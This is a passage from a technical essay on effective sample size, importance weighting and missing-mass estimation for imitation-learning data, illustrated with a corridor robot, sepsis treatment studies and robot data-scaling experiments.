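| 0 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 0.01 | 671 | 1,005 | 1,342 |
| 0.1 | 169 | 183 | 339 |
| 0.5 | 39 | 40 | 78 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 40 |

Even a correlation of 0.01, too small to notice by watching the recordings, makes the effective sample size a third smaller than the original sample. As the sessions get longer, the effective size approaches K/r, so at r = 0.1, recording more in the same 20 sessions can't raise it above 200 independent demonstrations.

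Near-copies are runs with r close to 1. They arise when a script replays the same motion, or when a team adds slightly cropped or brightened versions of its recordings. A dataset with ten exact copies of every demonstration has a design effect of 10, which cancels the tenfold increase in N. Near-copies within a session add to the existing correlation. If each session of 50 consists of ten groups of five near-copies, with r = 0.9 within a group and 0.1 between groups, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.9 + 45 × 0.1 = 9.1. The effective sample size of the 1,000 runs is then 110 instead of 169.

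Unequal session sizes reduce the effective sample size. With r = 1 and mₖ runs in session k, the effective size is (Σmₖ)²/Σmₖ². If one session has 810 runs and the other 19 have ten each, the log still has 1,000 runs in 20 sessions, but its effective size is only about 1.5.

### Several effective sizes for one log

The correlation r depends on which quantity is measured, so a dataset has a separate effective sample size for each quantity. If an operator spends a day picking up cups with a robot arm, the grip may differ a little from cup to cup, which makes r nearly 0 for grip position. The table does not move that day, so r is 1 for its height.

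In the corridor log, r is 1 for whether a person blocks the way, so the log is worth 20 demonstrations for estimating how often this happens. The estimate has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, compared with 0.2 for 1,000 independent runs, and the true rate is only 0.5%. The same log might be worth nearly 1,000 demonstrations for estimating how the expert steers around a dent in the floor. An effective size such as 169 therefore means little unless it is reported with the quantity being estimated.

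A team can normally estimate r by comparing the variation between sessions with the variation within them. This fails for the quantity that matters most here, because most datasets recorded this way contain no blocked corridor. With no variation of either kind, r is undefined, and the team has to know from how it recorded the sessions that r is 1. The effective size measures the precision of an average, so unless r is 0 or 1, it is not generally the right exponent for the chance of missing a state altogether.

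### Blocking

A guarantee for a learned policy has to hold for all the candidate policies at once, so bounding the variance of one average is not enough. The standard approach is blocking, which researchers usually credit to a 1994 paper by Bin Yu. It relies on states far apart in time being nearly independent. *An effective introduction to the Markov Chain Monte Carlo method* (Wang, 2022) illustrates this with two cities. Each year, 10% of the people in city A move to B and 80% of those in B move to A. The gap between the current population split and the long-run split, 8/9 in A and 1/9 in B, shrinks tenfold every year, so after five years the initial split has little effect.

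The mixing coefficient β(k) measures how much the state still depends on the past after k steps. It is the average distance between the state's distribution given everything up to k steps earlier and its distribution without that knowledge. A blocking proof cuts a recording of n steps into blocks of length k, with k large enough that β(k) is tiny, so blocks with another block between them are almost independent. The proof then replaces these blocks with truly independent ones, which adds about (n/k) × β(k) to the probability that the guarantee fails, and applies a theorem for independent data with each block as one observation. The sample size in the resulting guarantee is n/k.

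Ziemann, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Rates in Dependent Learning Theory*, point out that this deflation is a worst case. It would be correct if the recording contained each observation k times in a row, but real neighbouring steps differ somewhat, and the argument does not account for this.

The loss of sample size from blocking is easy to calculate for a process with two states, such as the one in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (Poudel, 2026), which switches between calm and crisis. If g is the sum of the two switching probabilities and C is 1 divided by the long-run share of the rarer state, a block length of ln(nC)/g is enough. For example, the corridor robot might make one continuous recording of 50,000 steps, in which the way is blocked 0.5% of the time and each person stays for 100 steps on average. Then g is about 0.01, C is 200,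 and each block needs 1,604 steps, so the recording counts as 31 observations. For estimating how often the way is blocked, the autocorrelation formula gives 253, since the correlation in such a process is (1 − g)ᵏ. Most of the difference comes from the logarithm, which is needed to make the blocks almost independent instead of merely weakly correlated.

### When correlated steps count in full

In some problems, even strong correlation between frames does little harm. Suppose a learner fits the steering angle to the robot's position by least squares, and the operator's hand shakes at every step. The error in the fit depends on the products of position and shake, summed over all frames. If each shake is independent of everything before it, these products are uncorrelated even when the position barely changes. Fifty frames from nearly the same spot therefore average out 50 separate shakes,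 although they contain no information about how to steer anywhere else.

Ziemann and colleagues prove a result of this kind without assuming that the noise is fresh at every step. They keep the blocks but use a different inequality for independent data. Take a quantity with mean zero that never exceeds b in size, and let V be the variance of a block's total divided by k. With probability at least 1 − δ, Bernstein's inequality limits the average to

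2√(V log(1/δ)/n) + 4bk log(1/δ)/(3n).

If the steps in a block are uncorrelated, V is the ordinary variance and the first term is the same as for independent data. If the steps are k exact copies, V is k times larger and the effective sample size is again divided by k. The block length appears explicitly only in the second term, which shrinks faster than the first as n grows. For n = 50,000, b = 1, V = 0.25 and δ = 0.05, the first term is about 0.008. The second is 0.004 for blocks of 50 steps but 0.2 for blocks of 2,500.

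The difficult part of the proof is making this hold for all candidate functions at once. For a model with d parameters and enough data, the resulting theorem bounds the squared error by a constant times V(d + log(1/δ))/n, where V is now the largest such variance among the relevant functions. The mixing time no longer multiplies the leading term, though correlation in the noise still affects the bound through V.

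Several conditions apply:

- The learner minimises squared error, so the theorem covers steering angles but not behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss.
- The process is stationary (its distribution doesn't change over time) and mixes fast enough.
- The set of candidate functions is convex or contains the true average response.
- A candidate that is small on average cannot be enormous in rare cases. Bounded smooth functions and many models with finitely many parameters satisfy this.
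- The recording is longer than a minimum length, called the burn-in.

The burn-in is where rare states cause trouble. For linear regression that contains the true function, with bounded features and noise, it is

n/k ≥ c × (B/√λ)^3.5 × (kb²/σ²) × (d + log(1/δ)).

Here c is an unspecified constant, B bounds the features, b and σ² are the bound and variance of the noise, and λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the average feature matrix. Since b² is at least σ², n must grow at least as fast as k². With one feature for "clear" and one for "blocked", λ equals the share of blocked steps. If 0.5% of steps are blocked, the factor (B/√λ)^3.5 is about 10,600, compared with 3.4 if half are blocked.

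The corridor log falls far short of the theorem's conditions. The way stays either blocked or clear throughout a session, so k is at least 2,500 steps and n/k is at most 20. The crossing also isn't stationary, because every run begins on the same side. The theorem shows that the deflation isn't inevitable, but it doesn't help when the critical state changes only between sessions.

*Nearly Instance-Optimal Parameter Recovery from Many Trajectories via Hellinger Localization* (Shekhtman, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studies many independent trajectories, which is closer to how teams record demonstrations. It compares three effective sample sizes for N trajectories of H steps. Treating each trajectory as one observation gives N. Blocking within trajectories gives NH/κ, where κ is the mixing time. The paper's method gives nearly NH. For 1,000 trajectories of 50 steps and a mixing time of 10, the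 effective sample sizes are 1,000, 5,000 and nearly 50,000.

Their argument starts by treating whole trajectories as independent observations. As in the work of Foster and colleagues on behaviour cloning, the squared Hellinger distance between the learned and true trajectory distributions then falls as 1/N. Close to the true parameters, this squared distance is about a quarter of the squared parameter error weighted by the Fisher information, which measures how strongly a trajectory's probability depends on the parameters. If every step adds some information, the Fisher information grows in proportion to H, so the squared parameter error must be of order 1/(NH).

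The method requires independent trajectories, a parametric model that contains the true process, maximum-likelihood fitting and some smoothness. The steps must also keep adding information about every parameter, a condition known as excitation. The process doesn't have to mix or even be stable. The paper verifies the required conditions for four examples, including a mixture of Markov chains and a simple sequence model with linear attention.

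Excitation fails for p, the rate at which people block the corridor. One run has Fisher information 1/(p(1 − p)) about p whether it lasts 50 steps or 5,000, because only the first step gives new information about p. The effective sample size for p is therefore the number of independent runs, while for a steering parameter in the same model it can be close to the number of steps.

The runs in the corridor log aren't independent either, so each session has to count as one trajectory, which gives 20 trajectories of 2,500 steps. For linear dynamics without a stability assumption, Shekhtman and colleagues cite a result that the effective sample size matches the total number of steps only if the number of trajectories is at least on the order of the state's dimension, and that this threshold can't be lowered. Twenty sessions might be enough for a robot whose state has a few coordinates, but hardly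 for one whose state has hundreds of image features.

### Weighting data from another policy

Correlation aside, the runs may come from a policy other than the one of interest. The ratio n/C* is one discount for this, based on the worst-covered state-action pair. Another comes from importance sampling, which gives each recorded run the weight

w = product over all steps of π(a | s)/b(a | s),

where π is the target policy and b is the behaviour policy. The environment's transition probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel out. The estimate of the target policy's return is the weighted average of the recorded returns.

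If the returns are independent, with equal variance σ² and no relation to the weights, this average has variance σ² × Σw²/(Σw)². Comparing that with σ²/n_eff gives

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw².

*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) credits this formula to the statistician Leslie Kish, who published it in 1965. The effective sample size is N when all weights are equal and falls to about 1 when a single weight dominates. The same formula applies to sessions of unequal size, with the session sizes in place of the weights.

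For large N, the result depends only on how far apart the two policies are. The average weight under the behaviour policy is 1, so the average squared weight is 1 + χ², where χ² = E[(w − 1)²] is the chi-square divergence between the two distributions of trajectories. Dividing the numerator and denominator of Kish's formula by N shows that

n_eff ≈ N/(1 + χ²).

Small differences between the two policies compound over a trajectory. If the squared weight for one step averages 1.1 regardless of earlier steps, then over 50 steps it averages 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, and a log of 1,000 trajectories has an effective sample size of about 8.5. If the target policy is deterministic, an average squared weight of 1.1 means that the behaviour policy picks the target's action 10 times out of 11. The chance that it does so 50 times in a row is 0.85%, so on average about 8.5 of the 1,000 trajectories match the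 target throughout, and the rest get a weight of zero.

At 100 steps, the same calculation gives 0.07 trajectories. Kish's formula can't return less than 1 when applied to actual weights, so in bad cases it overestimates the effective sample size, because the trajectories that would get the largest weights are missing from the log. With the deterministic target, about 93% of such logs contain no matching trajectory, and the formula gives 0/0.

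The reduction in effective sample size also depends on the estimator. If the task has only one state and a reward at each step, a team can reweight each step separately, and the 50,000 steps have an effective sample size of about 45,000. Methods that reweight steps by the ratio of the two policies' occupancies can do similarly well in larger problems, but they have to estimate that ratio. Whole-trajectory weights don't require a model of the environment, but every step multiplies the mismatch.

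Reinforcement learning for language models has the same problem when the responses come from a different version of the model than the one being trained. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) notes that a response's weight is the product of its tokens' weights, so a few responses can dominate an update. For a response of 1,000 tokens, an average squared weight of 1.005 per token reduces the effective sample size by a factor of about 147. Practical systems clip or truncate extreme weights, which lowers variance but biases the result.

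### Effective sizes in health records

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, studied the treatment of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Every four hours, the policy chose one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and drugs that raise blood pressure. On average, only 25 of the 3,855 test patients had received exactly the treatments that the learned policy recommended. For a policy that always chose the physicians' most common action, the number was still only 167.

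Gottesman and colleagues called these numbers effective sample sizes, but they counted patients with a non-zero weight, and that count is at least as large as Kish's number and usually larger. Patients who matched the learned policy had stays of 3.7 intervals on average, compared with 13 for all patients, because in a short stay the physician and the policy have fewer chances to disagree. One estimator ranked a policy of never treating anybody above all the others. The only patients who matched that policy were those physicians had left untreated, who were less ill to begin with.

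The newer numbers, all from Kish's formula, are no better.

| Work | Patients evaluated | Policy | Effective patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and Tang, 8-hour steps | about 2,757 | learned | 306 to 341 |
| Sun and Tang, 4-hour steps | about 2,757 | learned | 144 to 163 |
| Sun and Tang, 2-hour steps | about 2,757 | learned | 45 to 81 |
| Sun and Tang, 1-hour steps | about 2,757 | learned | 26 to 50 |
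| Rhee, two steps | 44,894 | learned | 94 |
| Pei and colleagues, 4-hour steps | 500 | language model with value-based selection | 1.9 |
| Pei and colleagues, 4-hour steps | 500 | imitation of clinicians | 2.5 |

Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, divided the same patients' records into steps of different lengths. Going from 8-hour to 1-hour steps reduced the effective number of patients to between a sixth and a thirteenth of its 8-hour value. A higher frame rate doesn't change the effective size for an average, but finer steps lower it here because each step gives the policies another chance to differ. The reported effective sizes are somewhat inflated because Sun and Tang capped the weights and mixed a little of the clinicians' behaviour into each policy. They also set a different minimum effective size for each step length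 when selecting policies, so the table partly reflects their choices. But the range of effective sizes available to them also shrank, from over 350 at 8 hours to about 80 at 1 hour on the validation data.

A short horizon doesn't guarantee a large effective sample size. Rhee's 44,894 stroke patients had only two decision points each, yet their effective sample size was 94. The largest weight was about 10¹⁵. A product of two ratios can only be that large if at least one exceeds 30 million, so the model of the physicians' behaviour must have assigned a probability below 1 in 30 million to an action a physician took. The estimated behaviour policy was therefore at least part of the problem. A robotics team can avoid this error by recording its own controller's action probabilities, but not when human operators choose the actions.

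Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, report that their policy improves on clinicians by 0.214 (95% interval 0.091 to 0.300), on a scale where survival counts as 1 and death as −1. But one patient has two thirds of the total weight, even after they capped the ratio at each step, which affected 47% of the steps. Their estimator combines the weights with a fitted model of the policy's value. With an effective sample size of 1.9, the weights can do little to correct errors in that model, so the result is about as trustworthy as the model. The interval doesn't include the model's uncertainty because it treats the model as fixed. When they tested a policy trained only to imitate clinicians, small errors at each step reduced 500 patients to an effective sample size of 2.5, which is perhaps more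 worrying for anyone who hopes to validate a cloned robot policy from logs.

### Applying both discounts

A log can be both correlated and off-target, and it is tempting to multiply the two discounts. For the corridor's 20 sessions with r = 0.5 and a squared weight of 117 per run, that would give 1,000/(117 × 25.5), or a third of a demonstration. This is too pessimistic. The variance of the weighted average depends on Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼρᵢⱼ, and if the weights within a session are independent of one another, the effective size is

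N / (1 + χ² + (m − 1)r),

which is about 7. The penalties add up because the few runs with large weights mostly come from different sessions, so they have little correlation left to lose. If one operator's habits make all the weights in a session large or small together, the loss is greater.

Neither discount accounts for states missing from the log. The 1,000 runs recorded mostly at night most likely include no blocked corridor. If the same careful expert is both the behaviour policy and the target policy, every weight is 1 and Kish's formula gives 1,000. Adding a weight for the difference between night and day changes nothing, because the corridor is clear in every recorded run and so every run gets the same weight. The effective sample size is then at its maximum, even though the log has no example of stopping for a person.

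## Estimating how much of the state distribution is unseen

The bounds for behaviour cloning depend on the missing mass, the probability that a newly sampled state is not in the dataset. A team cannot calculate this directly because it depends on unrecorded states, but can estimate it by checking how often a recording contains a state that appears nowhere else in the data.

### States seen exactly once

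The standard estimate of the unseen share of the state distribution is the number of states that appear exactly once, divided by the sample size. It is called the Good–Turing estimate, after Alan Turing, whose codebreaking team found it during the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good, who published it in 1953.

Suppose a team records 40 runs in four sessions of ten and notes what is in the corridor in each run.

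| In the corridor | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 24 |
| Parked cart | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Wet floor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Open door | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only the open door appears exactly once, so the estimate is 1/40, or 2.5%.

*Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator* (Hsu, 2025) derives this as a leave-one-out test. The test removes each run in turn and checks whether the other 39 contain its state. The Good–Turing estimate is the share of runs whose state is missing from the others. If the runs are independent, each removed run is a fresh draw relative to the rest, so the estimate is correct on average for a sample of n − 1 runs and nearly correct for n.

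With n independent samples, the mean squared error is at most about 0.62/n for any distribution. With 1,000 samples, the typical error is at most 2.5 percentage points. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* reduces the error further by searching for an estimator suited to the particular sample.

An error of 2.5 percentage points is acceptable if a third of the distribution is missing, but it is too large for checking whether the data lack a critical state with a probability of 0.5%. Favaro and Naulet (2023), in *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem*, prove that no estimator can guarantee a small relative error for every distribution. They point out that always estimating zero gives a small absolute error when the missing mass is small, but is useless as an estimate.

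A team can also calculate bounds on the missing mass. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) implies that, with 95% confidence, the missing mass of 1,000 independent samples is no more than 13 percentage points below the Good–Turing estimate. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (Maurer, 2022) gives an upper bound based on how many of the most recent samples were new when they arrived. If none of the last 500 of 1,000 runs showed a new state, the missing mass is at most 1.7% with 95% confidence.

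### Why slow recordings look complete

Neighbouring frames of a recording are not independent, so a removed frame is no longer a fresh draw. *Just Wing It* (Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj, 2024) gives an example in which the estimate is then far too low. At each step, a process stays in its current state with probability 1 − g and otherwise draws a new state uniformly from a very large set. A state can appear exactly once only if the process has just moved, so the estimate is at most g on average. If g is at most 1/4 and there are sufficiently many more states than steps, the true missing mass is at least 3/4 on average.

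For example, a recording of 50,000 frames with 10,000 possible states and g = 0.02 contains only about 1,000 state draws, so about 90% of the distribution is missing. A frame's state appears only once if the process moves just before and just after that frame and never returns, so the expected estimate of the missing share is about 0.02² × 0.9, or 0.04%. Doubling the frame rate halves g and lowers the estimate to about 0.01%, although the recording shows the same states.

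Copied demonstrations have a similar effect. *Estimating stationary mass, frequency by frequency* (Nakul, Muthukumar and Pananjady, 2025) describes a model by Chandra and Thangaraj in which each independent sample has some probability of being replaced by a fixed number of copies. If half the samples become five copies each, the dataset triples in size and half of the states that appeared once now appear five times. The estimate falls to a sixth of what it was, while the missing mass stays the same. If every sample is copied, the estimate is zero.

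Correlation doesn't always hurt the estimate this much. In *How Good Is Good-Turing for Markov Samples?*, Chandra, Thangaraj and Rajaraman (2024) show that the estimate's accuracy depends on how quickly the chance of avoiding a state falls over time, compared with how common the state is. For a state with probability π, each independent draw multiplies that chance by 1 − π, whereas each step of the slow process above multiplies it by the larger factor 1 − gπ. In word sequences from the *New York Times* and Charles Dickens, they found a relationship between these two quantities that helps explain why the estimate works well on text. A word rarely follows itself, but a robot's camera often shows nearly the same view for many frames.

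### Leaving out a window

Pananjady and colleagues correct the estimate by leaving out each frame's neighbours as well as the frame itself:

1. Choose a window size τ.
2. For each frame, set aside all frames fewer than τ steps away in either direction.
3. Check whether the frame's state appears anywhere in the rest of the recording.
4. The estimate is the share of frames whose state does not.

With τ = 1, this is the Good–Turing estimate. The calculation is fast because it needs only the first and last positions where each state appears. A frame counts as new if both positions for its state are fewer than τ steps away.

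The window must be long enough that a frame is almost independent of the frames outside it. A length τ of about t_mix log(n/t_mix) is sufficient, where t_mix is the mixing time. The mean squared error is then at most a constant times τ/n, regardless of the number of states. In the worst case, every estimator has an error of at least a constant times t_mix/n, so a better estimator could reduce the worst-case error by at most a logarithmic factor, up to constants.

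The error has two parts. The first arises because leaving out a window hides some states that the recording does contain. If we divide the recording into n/(2τ) separate blocks and leave out one at a time, a state disappears only when the omitted block is the only one containing it, so each state disappears at most once. Averaged over the blocks, this raises the estimate by at most 2τ/n. The second part is random error, whose variance is of order τ/n because the blocks behave roughly like n/(2τ) independent tests.

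In the example with 10,000 states, the mixing time is 69 frames, and the theorem requires a window of 326. With that window, the expected estimate is about 90%, close to the true missing mass. If the unspecified constant is 1, the typical error is at most 8 percentage points.

A team that doesn't know the mixing time can choose the window from the data. Pananjady and colleagues split the recording into thirds and estimate the first third's missing mass directly, as the fraction of frames in the last third that show states missing from the first. They then apply the windowed estimator to the first third with τ = 1, 2, 4 and so on, and keep the smallest window for which the squared difference between the two estimates is at most τ/(n/3). They have no proof that this works, and it is likely to fail if the conditions never change during the recording.

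In simulations with 1.2n equally likely states, larger windows barely worsened the estimate when the samples were independent. When the process stayed in the same state half the time, the Good–Turing estimate did not improve with longer recordings. A window of 4 still left a constant error, but a window of 8 removed most of it. The best window was 4 for a process that stayed in the same state 10% of the time, 16 at 50% and 64 at 90%. Choosing the window from the data worked well at 10% but needed much longer recordings at 90%.

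They also tested passages from *A Tale of Two Cities*, which has about 136,000 words and a vocabulary of 10,542. The missing mass, measured against the whole novel's word frequencies, fell from about 45% for 600-word passages to 10% for 19,200-word passages. Every window they tried, including τ = 1, gave similar errors, which fits the findings of Chandra and colleagues.

A state that appears once or twice may still be too rare to learn from, so a team may want to know the total probability of such states. Nakul and colleagues estimate the total probability of the states that appear exactly once, exactly twice, and so on. They use a windowed estimate for rare states and ordinary frequencies for those that appear at least about n^(1/3) times. The method also covers some processes with hidden states, which are closer to the case of a robot that sees only camera images. For a fixed window, the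 bound on the total error shrinks roughly as n^(−1/6), so halving it takes about 64 times as many frames. They show that the error for the missing mass alone is smaller if the distribution puts little weight on rarely seen states.

When copies of a sample are adjacent, a window as long as the number of copies removes the bias. Shuffling the file separates the copies, so no reasonable window will include them all.

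### Leaving out a session

A window of fixed length is a poor fit for demonstrations, because the correlation within a session need not fade with time. Pananjady and colleagues do not study sessions, but their argument suggests leaving out a whole session at a time. For K sessions, the estimate would be

(1/K) × Σ_k (share of session k's steps in states that no other session contains).

This is an inference from the leave-one-out argument, not a result they prove. If the sessions are independent draws from the same distribution, session k relates to the other K − 1 as a new session would. Each term, and therefore their average, has the same expected value as the share of unseen steps in a new session after K − 1 recorded ones. The runs within a session may depend on one another in any way.

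In the table of 40 runs, no state in session 4 appears in any other session, but every state in sessions 1 to 3 appears in at least one other. If the runs are equally long and each stays in one state, the estimate is 25%, ten times the Good–Turing estimate. The wet floor accounts for most of the difference. It appears in nine runs, so the Good–Turing estimate does not count it as rare, but all nine runs come from the same day.

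This check removes the bias from correlated runs, but it is imprecise when there are few sessions. If each of the K sessions shows only one state, the check is the Good–Turing estimate for K samples, and its typical error can be as large as 18 percentage points when K = 20.

In the corridor log, for example, there is a 90% chance that none of the 20 sessions has a blocked corridor, in which case the estimate is zero although 0.5% of the distribution is missing. There is a 9% chance that exactly one session has a blocked corridor, in which case the estimate is 5% although nothing is missing. The estimate averages 0.45% over all possible datasets, which is exactly the expected missing share after 19 sessions, but it is wrong for more than 99% of individual datasets.

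### An upper bound after zero sightings

For a critical state the team can name in advance, such as a blocked corridor, an upper bound is more useful than an estimate. If none of n independent draws contains the state, the 95% upper bound on its probability p is the value at which all n draws would miss it 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

| Independent draws | Chance of no blocked corridor if p = 0.5% | Upper bound on p after zero sightings | Possible loss in return at that bound |
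|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 runs | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.15 |
| 20 sessions | 90% | 13.9% | 7.0 |
| 598 sessions | 5% | 0.5% | 0.25 |

The first two rows describe the same files under different assumptions. If the runs were independent, 1,000 clear runs would be good evidence that people rarely block the corridor. If only the 20 sessions are independent, the data are still consistent with the corridor being blocked in one run in eight. The last column assumes that the robot loses its whole return of 50 whenever somebody is in the corridor.

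The bound for 20 sessions requires only that the sessions be independent. It remains valid even if a person can block the way for only part of a session. In that case, 13.9% is an upper bound on the probability that a session contains any blocked run, and the share of blocked runs cannot be larger than that probability.

The team has to name the state before looking at the data. If it names several and none of them appears, the bound applies to their combined probability. But it can't apply the formula to whatever turned out to be missing. In the example with 10,000 states, about 1,000 independent draws leave 90% of the distribution unseen, while the formula would give an upper bound of 0.3%.

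### What counts as the same state

All these estimates depend on which recorded states count as the same. The estimate is 100% if every camera image counts as its own state, because each state then appears only once, and zero if all images of the corridor count as one state.

Maurer replaces exact matches with a distance threshold r. A state counts as unseen if it is farther than r from every recorded state, and the estimated probability of an unseen state is the share of recorded states that are farther than r from all the others. For n independent samples, the typical error is at most √(7/n), or about 8 percentage points for n = 1,000.

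The choice of scale can matter much more than this error. Suppose the team groups the robot's distance from the centre line into intervals of equal width. The expert's distance has a standard deviation of 10 cm, so 1,000 independent steps leave these shares of the distribution unseen on average:

| Width of each interval | Expected missing mass |
|---|---|
| 10 cm | under 0.1% |
| 1 cm | 0.7% |
| 1 mm | 12% |
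| 0.1 mm | 76% |

A sensible width for a group of states is one over which the right action hardly changes. For steering, this might be a few centimetres. When a person is present, their position may matter more than the robot's, and grouping states only by the robot's position would never show that people are missing from the data. Measuring the distance between images can also hide this gap, because a person far down a corridor changes only a few pixels.

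High-dimensional features can also make it impossible to reliably estimate the average missing mass over possible datasets. Maurer gives an example in which almost all states are far from one another but close to a single rare state, so the missing mass is zero if the sample includes that state and nearly 100% if it doesn't. A team can still estimate the missing mass of the dataset it has, which is usually what it needs.

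### Conditions that the recording process excludes

Leave-one-out tests treat recorded states as if they were future ones, so they measure only what is missing from the distribution that produced the recordings. If the operators work only when the building is closed, a blocked corridor may have probability zero in that distribution. Blocked corridors then add nothing to the true missing mass, and an accurate estimate will not include them. The same happens if people walk into the corridor but the operators delete those runs as spoiled.

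Recording more night sessions doesn't help estimate how often people block the way by day. Even if the 1,000 runs in the night log were independent and nobody appeared in any of them, they would give an upper bound of 0.3% on the nighttime rate, which is below the daytime rate of 0.5%. To learn how much higher the daytime rate is, the team needs information from outside the log, such as a day spent counting the people in the corridor.

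## Robot experiments: more settings against more repetitions

If runs from the same session mostly repeat one another, a robotics team should gain more from recording in a new place than from recording again in an old one. Several groups have tested this by separately varying the number of settings and the number of demonstrations per setting. A setting can be a place, an object or a pair of the two, and it corresponds roughly to a session in the corridor example.

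### Thirty-two settings with 120 demonstrations each

In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied two tasks in depth. In one, a robot arm pours water from a bottle into a mug and puts the bottle on a coaster. In the other, it picks up a computer mouse and places it on a mat. The researchers trained a diffusion policy on demonstrations that people recorded with a hand-held gripper, which they could carry from room to room.

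For each task, they recorded three datasets: 32 objects in one environment, one object in 32 environments, and 32 environments with a different object in each. They aimed for 120 demonstrations per setting and ended up with 3,351 to 3,820 usable ones per dataset. They then trained policies on random subsets of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 settings, using between 1/32 and all of the demonstrations in each setting.

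The tests used only objects or environments that the policy had not seen in training. A tester scored each step of the task out of three points, and the total was scaled so that a perfect run scored 1. Several policies were run in random order from the same starting positions to limit the tester's bias.

The gap between the average score and 1 shrank roughly as a power of the number of settings. The fitted curves give these reductions each time the number of settings doubles:

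| What varied | Pouring water | Placing a mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | 39% | 38% |
| Environments | 44% | 28% |
| Both together | 33% | 38% |

The curves are rough because each is based on only six points. The curve for pouring water in new environments gives a gap of 1.18 for a single training environment, although the gap can't exceed 1. Lin and colleagues predict that a score of 0.99 on the mouse task would take 1,191 environment-object pairs, 37 times as many as they tried. Their curve for pouring water implies about 3,200 pairs. Both estimates depend on the gap continuing to shrink towards zero, which six points can't establish.

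More demonstrations in the same settings helped only at first. With 8, 16 and 32 environment-object pairs, scores levelled off at about 400, 800 and 1,600 demonstrations, or about 50 per pair. The design effect predicts a similar levelling off when demonstrations in the same setting are correlated.

The number of environments also mattered, independent of the number of objects. The next table compares three ways of arranging 16 environment-object pairs, each with 120 demonstrations before filtering.

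| Arrangement | Pouring water | Placing a mouse |
|---|---|---|
| 4 environments, 4 objects in each | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| 8 environments, 2 objects in each | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| 16 environments, 1 object in each | 0.74 | 0.70 |

Lin and colleagues therefore recommend 32 environments, with one object and 50 demonstrations in each. In eight new environments with new objects, policies trained this way succeeded in 85% of trials at pouring water and 92.5% at placing the mouse. The success rates on two further tasks were 87.5% for folding towels and 90% for unplugging a charger, and four people collected the data for both in one afternoon. Results varied widely between environments, and the standard error of the average for pouring water is about 7 percentage points.

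The recipe also depends on data from outside the experiment. The policy started from DINOv2, an image encoder extensively pretrained on other images. When Lin and colleagues trained an encoder of the same design on the demonstrations alone, the score for pouring water fell from 0.90 to 0.03.

The corridor log already has the recommended 50 runs per session, but following the rest of the recipe would hardly help with the critical state, in which a person blocks the way. If this occurs in 0.5% of settings, there is an 85% chance that it occurs in none of 32 settings. A policy could succeed in 90% of new corridors even if its training data contained no example of stopping for a person.

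### The same amount of data from more places

*Data Scaling for Navigation in Unknown Environments* (Suomela, Takahata and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with small sidewalk robots. The data came from an online game in which members of the public steer real robots. After cleaning, there were 4,565 hours of data from 161 locations in 35 countries. Each location contributed many repetitions of roughly the same route, driven by different people on different days.

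They trained 21 policies on subsets of these data and tested them at four sites in China, Kenya, Mauritius and Botswana. No training data came from within 95 km of a test site. With the total training data fixed at 128 hours, each doubling of the number of locations reduced navigation failures by about 15%. At that rate, halving the failures takes about 21 times as many locations. The trend showed no sign of levelling off up to 64 locations.

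More hours of data from the same locations made almost no difference. Suomela and colleagues estimate that the benefit stops at about 2 hours per location, which is less than the smallest amount they tested. The extra hours often came with a new operator and a new day, so in this experiment those changes helped much less than a new location.

Some new locations did not help. Policies trained on one set of eight locations got stuck spinning in circles at the Kenyan site, and adding more locations fixed this. With only four test sites, one such failure can noticeably change the average.

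Separate policies trained on 25 hours of recordings from each test site alone tended to ignore the goal and repeat the recorded route. They needed 1.86 interventions per 100 metres, compared with 0.86 for a policy trained on 153 other locations. Unlike the local policies, the policy trained elsewhere also avoided obstacles and stopped for pedestrians.

Suomela and colleagues seem to overstate their case slightly when they conclude that diverse data can largely replace demonstrations from the place of deployment. Adding the local recordings to the large dataset nearly doubled the average distance before the first failure, from 64 to 123 metres.

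*Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) reports that variety helps in pretraining too. Shi, Chen and colleagues pretrained a model on different tenths of a dataset with over a million trajectories, then trained it further on four household tasks. The average score was 0.28 with no pretraining, 0.33 with a tenth taken from only some of the scenes, 0.36 with a tenth limited to the most relevant tasks, and 0.46 with a random tenth of the trajectories from every task. The random tenth scored highest even though only 59% of its trajectories contained the skills that the tests required, compared with 71% for the relevant tasks.

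More demonstrations still helped once the mix of tasks was broad. Going from 100,000 to a million raised the score from 0.47 to 0.58. But the fitted curve implies that each doubling closes only about 5% of the remaining gap, so large gains would require many more demonstrations.

Other kinds of variety have received less attention. Shi and colleagues cite work by Saxena and others that identifies camera viewpoints and the spatial arrangement of objects as important to vary. Variety of robots seems to matter less. On a new real robot, a model pretrained on one type of robot scored 0.43 and a model pretrained on many types scored 0.38, though the two pretraining datasets also differed in other ways.

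### Many situations or many responses

A dataset can be varied because it shows many situations or because it shows many responses to the same situation. Entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a distribution is, splits in the same way:

entropy of (state, action) = entropy of state + average entropy of action given state.

The experiments above mostly increased the first term, but increasing the second can make learning harder. Suppose a cart sometimes stands in the middle of the corridor, and operators pass it on the left half the time and on the right the other half. A learner that predicts the steering angle by least squares will average the two and drive into the cart, and more demonstrations will only make it estimate that average more precisely.

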